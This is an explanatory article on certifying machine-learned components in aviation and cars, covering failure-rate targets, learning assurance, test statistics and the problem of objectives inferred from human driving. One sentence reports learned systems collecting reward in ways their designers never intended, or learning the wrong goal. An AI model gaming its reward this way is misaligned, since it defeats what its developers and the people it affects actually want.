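# How aviation and automotive certification treats machine-learned components whose objectives are inferred from people

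## What does certification check, and what is an inferred objective?

In certification, an independent body confirms in writing that a product meets specified requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, starts from roughly this definition, which applies to a whole airliner as well as a single piece of software. In both aviation and the car industry, engineers start with a written statement of what the system must do, then gather evidence that it does so.

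Machine learning unsettles that starting point. A learning-enabled component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training usually needs an objective, a quantity that the component should make large or small. Engineers call it a reward when larger is better and a cost when smaller is better. They write some objectives down themselves, estimate others from recordings of what people do, or leave the goal unstated and train the component to copy the recordings. An objective that comes from people in either of the last two ways is an inferred objective, and there may be no written requirement behind it for a certifier to check.

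### From an aircraft function to a line of code

Ground spoilers are panels on an airliner's wing that rise after touchdown to stop the wing from lifting, so the wheels carry enough weight to brake. A simplified example of how a manufacturer might certify the software that controls them shows the usual chain of evidence.

It begins with a hazard assessment. Engineers consider the function, raising the panels after landing, and work out what would happen if the panels failed to rise or rose at the wrong time. Panels that stay down lengthen the landing roll. If they rise during the final approach, the aircraft could come down short of the runway, which the engineers would probably class as catastrophic. The class determines how rare the event must be. The scale below comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular that describes one accepted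 way of showing that an airliner's systems are safe.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
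| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

In addition to the calculation, the manufacturer must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophic event, so the spoiler design would need more than one independent signal that the aircraft is on the ground.

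The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. The British authority of the time put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours for all systems together. It then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each. The figure rests on round guesses, but the FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) apply it to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life and find about one chance in ten that a given critical system fails in this way even once.

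Probabilities like these suit parts that wear out or break, but software does neither. Its faults are present from the start, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and they appear only when a particular input triggers them. For complex systems the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned work meant to give confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and code. This work is more rigorous when the possible failure is worse. Aviation grades the rigour in development assurance levels (DAL), from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. The spoiler software would be level A.

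The engineers would then follow DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and write software requirements precise enough to test. One might read, "Command the panels up only if the left main wheels carry weight, the right main wheels carry weight and the thrust levers are at idle." A programmer writes that as a single condition in the code, and a reviewer must be able to trace the line back to the requirement and the requirement back to the aircraft function. Level A testing has to show that each of the three inputs can change the outcome on its own. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough to show this, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time.

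If the tests pass, the engineers have *verified* the software against this requirement, which means they have shown that it does what the requirement states. Suppose the aircraft then lands in a crosswind and touches down on one side first. Until the wheels on the other side settle, they carry no weight, so the panels stay down and the brakes can do little to slow the aircraft. The software met the requirement, but the requirement was wrong. *Validation* is meant to catch such errors by showing that the stated requirements are correct and complete for what people want from the system. The FAA expects both, but validation is harder to define because no set of four tests can settle whether a requirement is right. Engineers consult pilots, run simulations and study past accidents, and they need a written requirement to check against what they learn.

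### How cars reach the road

Car makers grade rigour in a similar way under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) run from A to D, with D the strictest, which is the reverse of the order in aviation.

The larger difference is who checks the result. Under the European Union's type-approval system, an authority must verify that a vehicle complies with the standards before the manufacturer may market it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without an authority's approval, as ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* explains. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defends self-certification in its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) as cheaper and quicker than government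 testing before sale. NHTSA has nevertheless run its own compliance testing programme since 1968.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules accommodate both models. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, one version provides for international type approval, and countries can write the other into national law and apply it through self-certification or their own approval systems. Under any of these arrangements, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and a long record without accidents is an obvious kind of evidence to use.

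### What failure-free testing can show

If a component fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Testers who see no failure in n hours can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/n, and ln(20) is very nearly 3, so n failure-free hours support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

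Testers need about three billion failure-free hours to bring that bound down to one failure in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates the same rule, with a multiplier of 4.6 instead of 3 for 99% confidence.

Proving safety through testing is hardly easier for cars, although people tolerate far more deaths on the road than in the air. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation result that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. The RAND study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concludes that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the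 necessary distances.

One way researchers have tried to get round the problem is to bring in prior belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian analysis, an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should expect only a one-half chance of another t hours without one. An observer who wants to end up very confident must therefore start out nearly as confident. Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In data Littlewood and Strigini present from a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total test time grew almost twelvefold. Running several separately written versions and taking a vote is also not enough. Inputs that are hard for one version tend to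 be hard for the others, so the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The 3/n bound also rests on assumptions that testers can rarely guarantee. Among these, Ladkin insists that test inputs must have the same distribution as inputs in service, and that testers must notice every failure. Hidden dependencies can also undermine the result. In one case Ladkin recounts, developers assured the assessors that their program did not use satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Learned components are especially vulnerable to changes in inputs. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella warn in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) that accuracy on a test set can create too much confidence, because relying on it assumes that future data will resemble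 past data.

Testing alone therefore cannot justify certifying a critical component. Certifiers also rely on requirements and on evidence that engineers traced them into the design. How much of this engineers can provide for a learned component depends on where its objective came from.

### Four sources of a goal

Imagine a self-driving car on a slip road, about to join a motorway. A van is approaching in the nearest lane. The car's merge planner, the software that selects when and how to join, generates several possible manoeuvres and picks the one with the lowest cost:

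cost = *a* × (seconds the car loses) + *b* × (braking it imposes on others, in m/s²)

A real planner would have more terms, for comfort or clearance, but two are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose pulling out now loses the car no time and makes the van brake at 2 m/s², while waiting loses four seconds and makes nobody brake. The penalty is 2*b* for pulling out and 4*a* for waiting, so the car pulls out whenever *b* is less than twice *a*. Neither manoeuvre causes a collision. The ratio of *b* to *a* expresses how much inconvenience a driver may impose on other people, and the developers need a source for it.

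Some parts of the car involve no such judgement. The planner needs to know how far away the van is, and developers can train a network to estimate this from **labelled examples**. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes supervised learning as fitting a function to inputs paired with the desired outputs. Here the desired output is a distance, so engineers can specify the function without relying on the examples. They can require an estimate within half a metre, say, for any vehicle closer than 80 metres, then measure the true distance with another instrument and count the errors.

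For the merge, developers can supply a **hand-written reward**. They might choose *a* and *b* by judgement, or write a reward and leave the rest to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Tambon and colleagues use a lane-merging component as their example of reinforcement learning. A certifier can read and dispute a written reward, which is valuable, but the reward may still poorly express what its designer wanted. Ellis and colleagues describe systems that collect reward in ways the designer never intended. They also describe a case in which the reward could be sound but the agent learns the wrong goal. A programmer believes that the agent has learned to reach a goal square on a grid, but because of how the programmer set up the training environment, it has learned to reach a green square.

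If nobody can say what *b* ought to be, developers can use a **reward estimated from people**. They record human drivers merging and search for the weights that best explain the drivers' choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. If a driver pulled out in front of the van, that is some evidence that *b* is below 2*a*, and if the driver waited, that is some evidence that it is above. Developers can also learn from how people rank a system's attempts, or from when they take over because it goes wrong. It is hard to say how precisely behaviour determines a reward, and even if the estimates of *a* and *b* are good, the certifier has no requirement to compare them with.

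The remaining option is **direct copying**, in which developers drop the weights and train a network to reproduce what the recorded drivers did with the wheel and pedals in each situation. This is imitation learning in the narrow sense; Ellis and colleagues also use the term for learning from rankings and interventions. The mathematics can be the same as for the distance estimator, with the drivers' actions as the labels, so the two are easy to confuse. But no instrument can measure whether the driver should have pulled out, as one can measure the van's distance. Any trade-off between progress and courtesy is implicit in the network's parameters, so there is no ratio to inspect.

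A merge planner with weights estimated from human driving has an inferred objective, and so does a network that copies the drivers. Developers of either system can still write requirements for its behavior, such as never colliding and never making another driver brake harder than 3 m/s². They can verify those requirements, and for the planner with weights they can also verify that the code computes the weighted sum correctly. A planner with *b* equal to *a*, which pulls out in front of the van, could pass all of these checks, and so could one with *b* equal to 3*a*, which waits.

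Validating the ratio requires a statement of what it should be, and the developers turned to the recordings because they had no such statement. The recordings do not provide one either, since the drivers in them may have been late for work or may come from a city where everybody pushes in. The lack of a requirement also undermines statistical testing. A tester who watches the planner for n hours can count collisions and apply the 3/n rule to them. To count overly aggressive merges, the tester first needs a requirement that separates acceptable from unacceptable merging, and nobody has written one.

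## How are aviation authorities adapting certification to learned components?

Aviation authorities have begun with learned components that are far easier to specify than a merge planner. Pai (2025) examines one such component, a warning system for taxiing aircraft, in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A neural network detects No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system alerts the pilots if they are approaching an area closed to them. Anyone can check whether a photograph contains a sign, so engineers can state what the network should do and count how often it fails. The standards for conventional software still do not fit the network, and the FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), are adapting them in different ways.

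### Why the existing standards do not fit

Engineers use two main standards to turn an aircraft function into working software. ARP4754 covers the steps from the function to each system's requirements, and DO-178C covers the steps from those requirements to tested code. Both rest on the assumption that people specify a system's behaviour and then design it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain where this assumption fails. Two of them work for helicopter makers and the third works for the avionics company Collins Aerospace.

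A reviewer of the ground-spoiler software can look up the requirement behind a line of code, but nobody can do this for the sign detector. Its behaviour depends on weights, the numbers that set how strongly each simulated neuron influences the next, and a large network has millions of them. The training algorithm adjusted all the weights together, and changing one affects the response to many different images, so no single weight can be traced to a requirement to detect signs from 85 metres away. An FAA research plan describes low-level traceability as neither appropriate nor feasible for many AI technologies.

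Structural coverage also fails for neural networks. For conventional software, testers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. If a line never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line does something the requirements don't call for. A program that runs a neural network repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image, and only the numbers change. One photograph of an empty taxiway can therefore produce 100% coverage, even if the tester has never shown the network a sign. Cofer (2023) had already warned in a talk that coverage of a network cannot reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or a shortage of data.

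Learned components also weaken the distinction between parts, which have failure rates, and software, which has assurance levels. Pai expects authorities to demand both from a learned component. A network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer for the same image, right or wrong. But some images turn up more often than others in service, so there is a definite probability that the network will get the next one wrong. Engineers have to allow for errors they expect to remain in the sign detector, whereas they try to remove every error they can find from the spoiler software.

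### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA is adapting certification through learning assurance, which it defines as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle new inputs, and withstand disturbances.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, working down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests at each level. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W. The W comes from two joint reports by EASA and Daedalean, a developer of neural-network landing guidance, according to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean Concludes Joint FAA Project on Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance*.

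Developers first draw a boundary around the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing needed to run them. The constituent is treated as a single unit for assurance. In Pai's example, it contains the network, the code that prepares the camera images, and the logic that decides whether enough images showed a sign.

Requirements for this unit come from the ordinary safety assessment. Pilots look out for signs themselves, so a faulty alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides that limit among the parts of the system, allows for two signs per flight, and arrives at a limit of 2 in 10,000 on the probability of missing a sign during a taxi operation. The system takes twelve images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses a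 sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses out of twelve is about 1 in 20,000, well below the limit. The requirement for the network can then be a miss rate of at most 10% per image.

A written requirement such as "detect signs in rain" cannot be traced to particular weights in a network, because nothing inside the network corresponds to it. Developers instead describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network has to work. They might list the distance to the sign, the aircraft's speed, the weather and the light, with a permitted range for each. An engineer can then trace the requirement to a range in that description, to the images that cover the range, and to the version of the network trained on them. A reviewer who finds hardly any images of wet signs at dusk has found a gap. This partly replaces conventional traceability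 but is weaker, because it shows only that the developers supplied relevant examples. The reviewer still has to test what the network does with a wet sign.

The data therefore need requirements of their own. EASA expects developers to show that the data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of conditions in service. Pham (2025), the FAA's chief scientific adviser on machine learning, warns in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* that oversampling part of the operational design domain can shift the model.

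*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), describes how developers divide their examples into three sets: training data to build the model, validation data to tune it and test data to measure its performance. (The name "validation data" can be confusing here, because tuning a model has little to do with showing that its requirements are right.) Developers must keep the test data out of the earlier steps, or they would be measuring the network's performance on examples that had already shaped it. They must also record the whole process, from collecting the data to the final training run, so that an auditor can work out how a particular version was produced.

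Developers then need evidence that the trained network generalises and is robust. Generalisation is its ability to perform well on inputs that were not in its training data, and EASA wants developers to put a numerical bound on it. Robustness is its ability to keep working when the input changes a little or conditions are unusual. For the sign detector, engineers could add noise to an image or simulate dirt on the lens, then check whether the network misses a sign it had previously detected.

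The last step is to move the network to the aircraft. Developers train on powerful computers and may then have to fit the result onto a small avionics processor, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. Small rounding differences could push a borderline detection below the threshold, so the earlier test results would apply to a slightly different network. Developers must document each conversion and show that it has not degraded the network's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that checking the software and hardware items separately cannot show this, so engineers have to test the network again once it is running as part of the larger system.

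Agogino and colleagues list the evidence for each of these steps but do not say how much would be enough. Statistics gives part of the answer, at least for generalisation.

### What 10,000 test samples can establish

Suppose developers test the sign detector on n independent images that contain signs and measure its miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this measurement is off by more than some margin ε:

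P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 99% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives a margin of ε = √(ln(200)/2n). With 10,000 images, that is √(5.30/20,000), or about 0.016, so the true rate lies within about 1.6 percentage points of the measured one. If the network missed 8% of the test images, the developers could be confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such images in general. A measured rate of 9% would be too high to support that claim. Pai wants a margin of 1.2 points and 99.9% confidence, which takes 26,393 images.

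The limit for a major failure is 0.00001 per flight hour. The margin above is 0.016, more than 1,600 times as large, and developers would need about 26 billion samples to shrink it to 0.00001. Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary when errors are very rare. For a test with no errors at all, the 4.6/n rule from Ladkin's table gives a bound of 0.00001 with only 460,000 samples.

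These comparisons mix two units, however. The target is in failures per flight hour, while the test measures wrong answers per image. Converting between them requires knowing how many images matter in an hour and how many wrong answers it takes to cause a failure. The twelve-image vote greatly reduces the accuracy needed on each image. If a missed sign were a major failure, the limit would be a hundred times stricter, at 2 in a million per taxi operation with the allowance divided as before. With the same vote, a network that missed about 6% of images would still meet that limit, so one with a measured miss rate of 4% on 10,000 images would pass.

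That result depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. The twelve images show the same sign over a few seconds, so low sun or mud could spoil them all. If the network either found the sign in every image or missed it in every image, a 6% miss rate per image would mean missing 6% of signs, 30,000 times the limit. Certifiers therefore need evidence about how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

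The measurement also requires a correct answer for every test sample, and nobody has one for merging. Testing a planner on ten thousand merges could therefore measure only how closely it matches the recorded drivers, to within 1.6 percentage points.

### Europe's proposed rules and the unfinished standard

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a human, Level 2 systems work with a human who supervises them, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. In March 2024, EASA published a second concept paper with objectives for the first two levels. It describes the paper as usable but not definitive guidance, but has applied it in certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements an authority sets for a particular product when existing rules do not cover it.

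EASA is drafting binding rules for AI in aviation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft rule change issued for comment. The draft contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at Levels 1 and 2. EASA says the draft responds to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more kinds of AI.

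Developers will also need an agreed way to meet such rules. For ordinary software they have DO-178C, which both authorities accept. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working since 2019 on an equivalent for machine learning. The draft, known as both ED-324 and ARP6983, follows the W-shape. It applies learning assurance to the machine learning constituent and existing standards to the hardware and software that run it.

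The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) will cover only components at assurance level C or below that finish learning before they enter service. Level C is for software whose failure would be major. Developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B, so it would cover the sign detector but not a network that controlled the ground spoilers. The committee could not agree on guidance for the higher levels, and EASA's initial policy has the same cap. Developers also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system, although a run-time monitor may separately justify less stringent requirements.

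Progress on ED-324 has been slow. A first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That summer the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including worked use cases, is due in mid-2027.

### The Recommended Cruise Level case

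Collins Aerospace took a learned component to the FAA without waiting for the standard. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best cruising altitude for a flight. Collins replaced an existing algorithm, which needed a lot of computing power, with a compact neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function needed only level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues say Collins picked the function for this reason, as a low-risk way to work out what evidence the FAA would want.

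The FAA handles novel questions like this through issue papers, which record how an applicant and the agency have agreed to resolve a certification problem. Collins began with a white paper in three parts. The first described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The second explained where the training data came from, how the engineers selected them, and which tools and settings they used in training. The third presented test results to show that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

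The two sides then worked out how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded the result in an approved issue paper that applies to several Technical Standard Orders, its minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network still had to meet the full rigour of level D. The process took more than a year, even for such a modest function. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying on an industry panel that the aim had been to test the certification path, not to offer a new capability.

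This is good evidence that the FAA will accept a neural network within its existing process, at least at a low level. It is weaker evidence that the FAA will approve a finished product, because an issue paper settles how to show compliance but does not approve equipment for installation. Most of the public detail also comes from people at Collins, including Cofer.

Another advantage of the function was that the network replaced an existing algorithm, so engineers could presumably run that algorithm on the ground to get the right answer for as many test cases as they liked. Developers of a merge planner have no such algorithm.

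### Has EASA approved a learned system?

In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said that the agency's framework would enable certification of a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. According to an undated article by Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, the likely first use is a system that warns pilots when they risk running off the end of the runway.

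EASA has since approved such a system, a runway overrun alert for Embraer's E-Jet E2 airliners, according to *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié* (Le Journal de l'Aviation, July 2026). The system continually recalculates whether the aircraft has enough room to stop, based on its speed, weight, flap setting and braking capacity and the state of the runway. The report mentions algorithms but not machine learning, and engineers can write a calculation like this by hand.

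The approval therefore does not show that EASA has certified a learned system. EASA's (2026) list of its recent work for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities contains guidance, proposed rules and research, but no certified learned system. The first approval is most likely still to come, about a year later than EASA expected.

### Should certifiers judge the process or the finished model?

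EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to projects. Applicants can see early what they will have to show, but much of the guidance predates any experience of approving a learned system. The FAA prefers to start from applications. Its 2024 roadmap calls for using existing rules unless they are clearly inadequate, beginning with low-risk functions, and keeping "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, separate from "learning" AI, which changes in service. This gives the FAA experience with real cases, but early applicants have to negotiate their evidence without knowing what will be enough.

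The authorities also differ over ED-324, which both have helped to draft. EASA's main worry is whether the standard will arrive in time to support its rules. The FAA objects more fundamentally that the draft focuses more on the development process than on evaluating the model installed on the aircraft. Pham supports this view by arguing that an item's requirements come from the system around it and do not depend on how the developer builds it, so checks against those requirements should not depend on that either.

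In meetings with industry, the FAA has set out six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and then show that the deployed system meets them. The table illustrates the six characteristics using the sign detector.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the development data | Share of labelled images it gets right |
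| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Response to signs in normal light, and in heavy snow if the domain excludes snow |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error when the model is in use | Estimated miss rate on new images |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | A 99% interval around the miss rate |
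| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes slightly | Effect of camera noise on detections |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data cover all valid inputs | Images from every distance and in all permitted light |

EASA, by contrast, holds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it." The FAA's own list partly supports this, because it includes data completeness, which concerns how developers built the model and which nobody can establish by examining the finished network alone. The drafting committee describes its standard as both performance-based and process-based. The two sides differ less than their slogans suggest, and a joint FAA project with Daedalean has already tested whether the W-shaped process can satisfy the intent of American certification.

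The strength of the FAA's position probably depends on the assurance level. At levels C and D, developers can sometimes collect enough test data to help show whether a component meets the required failure rate, as the sign detector shows. They cannot do this at level A, even for conventional software. If learned components move up to the higher levels, tests of the deployed model will provide less of the evidence needed for certification, and developers will need more evidence from other sources.

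Under the FAA's definition of behaviour, any output inside the operational design domain counts as intended. This is awkward for inferred objectives. A merge planner that forces its way in front of a van, on a clear day and on the type of road it was built for, would be showing intended behaviour unless a requirement prohibited it.

American manufacturers largely agree with the FAA. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* urge regulators to judge the safety of the whole system and leave the model unregulated. They would also keep bias and discrimination out of aviation rules, although EASA's proposal covers ethics. Ford similarly argues that certifiers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a network. But not everyone in the industry thinks existing methods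 apply easily to learned components. On the same panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation called data traceability a new challenge, because developers must prove that their training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will encounter.

Bezzecchi and colleagues care most about a single route to approval. If the US and European authorities demand different evidence, manufacturers will have to certify the same component twice, and the cost could keep it off aircraft. The researchers want both authorities to accept ED-324 once it is ready and to recognise each other's findings under the existing US-EU aviation safety agreement.

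The manufacturers' association also argues that a learned system should not face stricter safety requirements than a conventional one with the same risk. That is a reasonable rule for how often a system may fail, but it does not settle what evidence a developer must provide in place of traceability. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report published in June 2026 on research that ended in 2024, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

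## How do automotive standards treat learned components?

The car industry already has an AI-specific standard, ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. It is meant to work alongside two older standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but cannot cope with a situation.

A merge planner that gives other drivers too little weight is a good test of all three. Suppose the recordings of human drivers lead the developers to set *a* and *b* equal. If waiting would delay the car by four seconds, the planner pulls out whenever the van would have to brake at less than 4 m/s². That is inconsiderate, but the van's driver can brake that hard. In heavy traffic, waiting might take ten seconds, and the planner then pulls out even if the van would have to brake at almost 10 m/s², which few vans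 can do even on a dry road. Yet the software has no bugs, and it uses the weights that the developers estimated.

### Faults

According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers systematic faults and random hardware faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. A minus sign typed instead of a plus in the cost formula is a systematic fault, while a damaged memory cell that changes *b* from 1 to 0.1 is a random hardware fault.

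Engineers list the hazards that such malfunctions could cause and grade each one by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily somebody could still prevent the accident. Pulling out in front of a van at motorway speed would rate badly on all three for a driverless car, so the planner would probably need ASIL C or D. Its developers would have to review and test the code rigorously and use hardware that detects corrupted memory.

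These measures protect the weights from corruption but do not check whether they are right. If *b* equals *a* because that value fit the recordings, and the program adds up the costs correctly, nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 26262 leaves the quality of a correctly working function to other standards.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Its central idea is the functional insufficiency, which can be a limit on performance, such as a camera that cannot see through fog, or a gap in the specification, such as no stated limit on how hard the car may make others brake. An insufficiency causes harm only in certain circumstances, which engineers call triggering conditions. Heavy traffic is a triggering condition for the merge planner because it raises the penalty for waiting.

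Engineers sort driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they know about a scenario and whether the car's behaviour in it is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: light traffic, where the van has to brake only gently | Area 2: heavy traffic, where the planner accepts 8 m/s² to avoid a ten-second wait |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: unusual lane markings that nobody tested but the planner handles well | Area 3: a van towing a trailer that swings out when the driver brakes at 4 m/s² |

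Engineers aim to make the two hazardous areas small enough. They shrink area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, by searching for them in simulation, on test tracks and on the road. Each one they find moves into area 2, the known hazardous scenarios. They then change the design or restrict where the car may operate until the scenario is no longer hazardous.

Nobody can list what remains in area 3, so engineers have to estimate how often the car would encounter it. If they simulate 100,000 merges and find no new hazardous scenario, the 3/n rule puts the rate below about 3 in 100,000 merges with 95% confidence.

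Engineers therefore need an acceptance criterion, which sets how much risk is tolerable, to judge whether the areas are small enough. They also need to know what counts as a hazard, and both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. A merge that makes the van brake at 8 m/s² on a wet road could cause a crash, so it belongs in area 2 even if nobody knows the right value of *b*. A merge that makes the van brake at 2 m/s² to save four seconds may be inconsiderate, but it injures nobody, so it belongs in area 1.

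SOTIF analysis can thus catch the planner's dangerous merges without correcting its objective. The developers might limit how hard the planner can make other vehicles brake to 3 m/s². This would remove the hazard in heavy traffic, but the planner would still push in when the braking required was below that limit.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Developers using ISO/PAS 8800 first decide which parts of the system it applies to. The code that computes the weighted sum can stay under ISO 26262, while the learned weights and the process that produced them come under ISO/PAS 8800. Developers then follow an AI safety life cycle that runs from requirements through data, training and testing to monitoring in service, returning to earlier steps when they find a problem.

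*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists six kinds of input for deriving the AI safety requirements. The examples here are for the merge planner.

| Input | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional requirements | Join the motorway before the slip road ends |
| Safety requirements allocated to the AI system | Never make another driver brake harder than 3 m/s² |
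| Definition of the input space | Closing speeds up to 60 km/h, on wet or dry roads |
| AI safety properties | A small error in the van's estimated distance must not lead to an unsafe merge |
| Safety analyses | The planner accepts harder braking as the wait grows |
| Insufficiencies found in operation | Vans with trailers need more room than expected |

Together these might produce a testable requirement that the planner never choose a merge that requires anyone to brake harder than 3 m/s², at closing speeds up to 60 km/h, on wet or dry roads, even if its distance estimate is off by 5%.

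The developers can also work out what data they need. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how to trace each data requirement back to a safety requirement, which is similar to what EASA expects for aircraft. It takes properties such as completeness and independence from ISO/PAS 8800. For completeness, the developers need recordings of merges on wet roads, because the requirement mentions wet roads. For independence, they should not train and test the planner on the same commuters, because it would then score better for having learned those people's habits.

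A component can still learn the wrong ratio from a complete and independent data set if the recordings come from a city where everybody pushes in.

Some errors will remain after training, and ISO/PAS 8800 allows for this. Developers analyse the remaining insufficiencies and judge whether they could contribute to harm. They may collect more data, narrow the permitted inputs or add a separate component that checks the output. They must then argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they monitor the system in use. If drivers report trouble with trailers, for example, developers use those reports in the next round of requirements.

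The second row of the table is the weak point. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. It says this hasn't been done for Level 3 systems, which drive the car in certain conditions while a person stays ready to take over. These levels are set by the standards body SAE, run from 0 to 5, and are unrelated to EASA's. A vehicle-level criterion might limit injuries per million kilometres. Turning that into a braking limit of 3 m/s² requires knowing how often hard braking leads to a crash and how many crashes are acceptable during merging.

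The step is much easier for some components. The case study in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* concerns a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. Engineers can measure that charge, just as they can measure the distance to the van.

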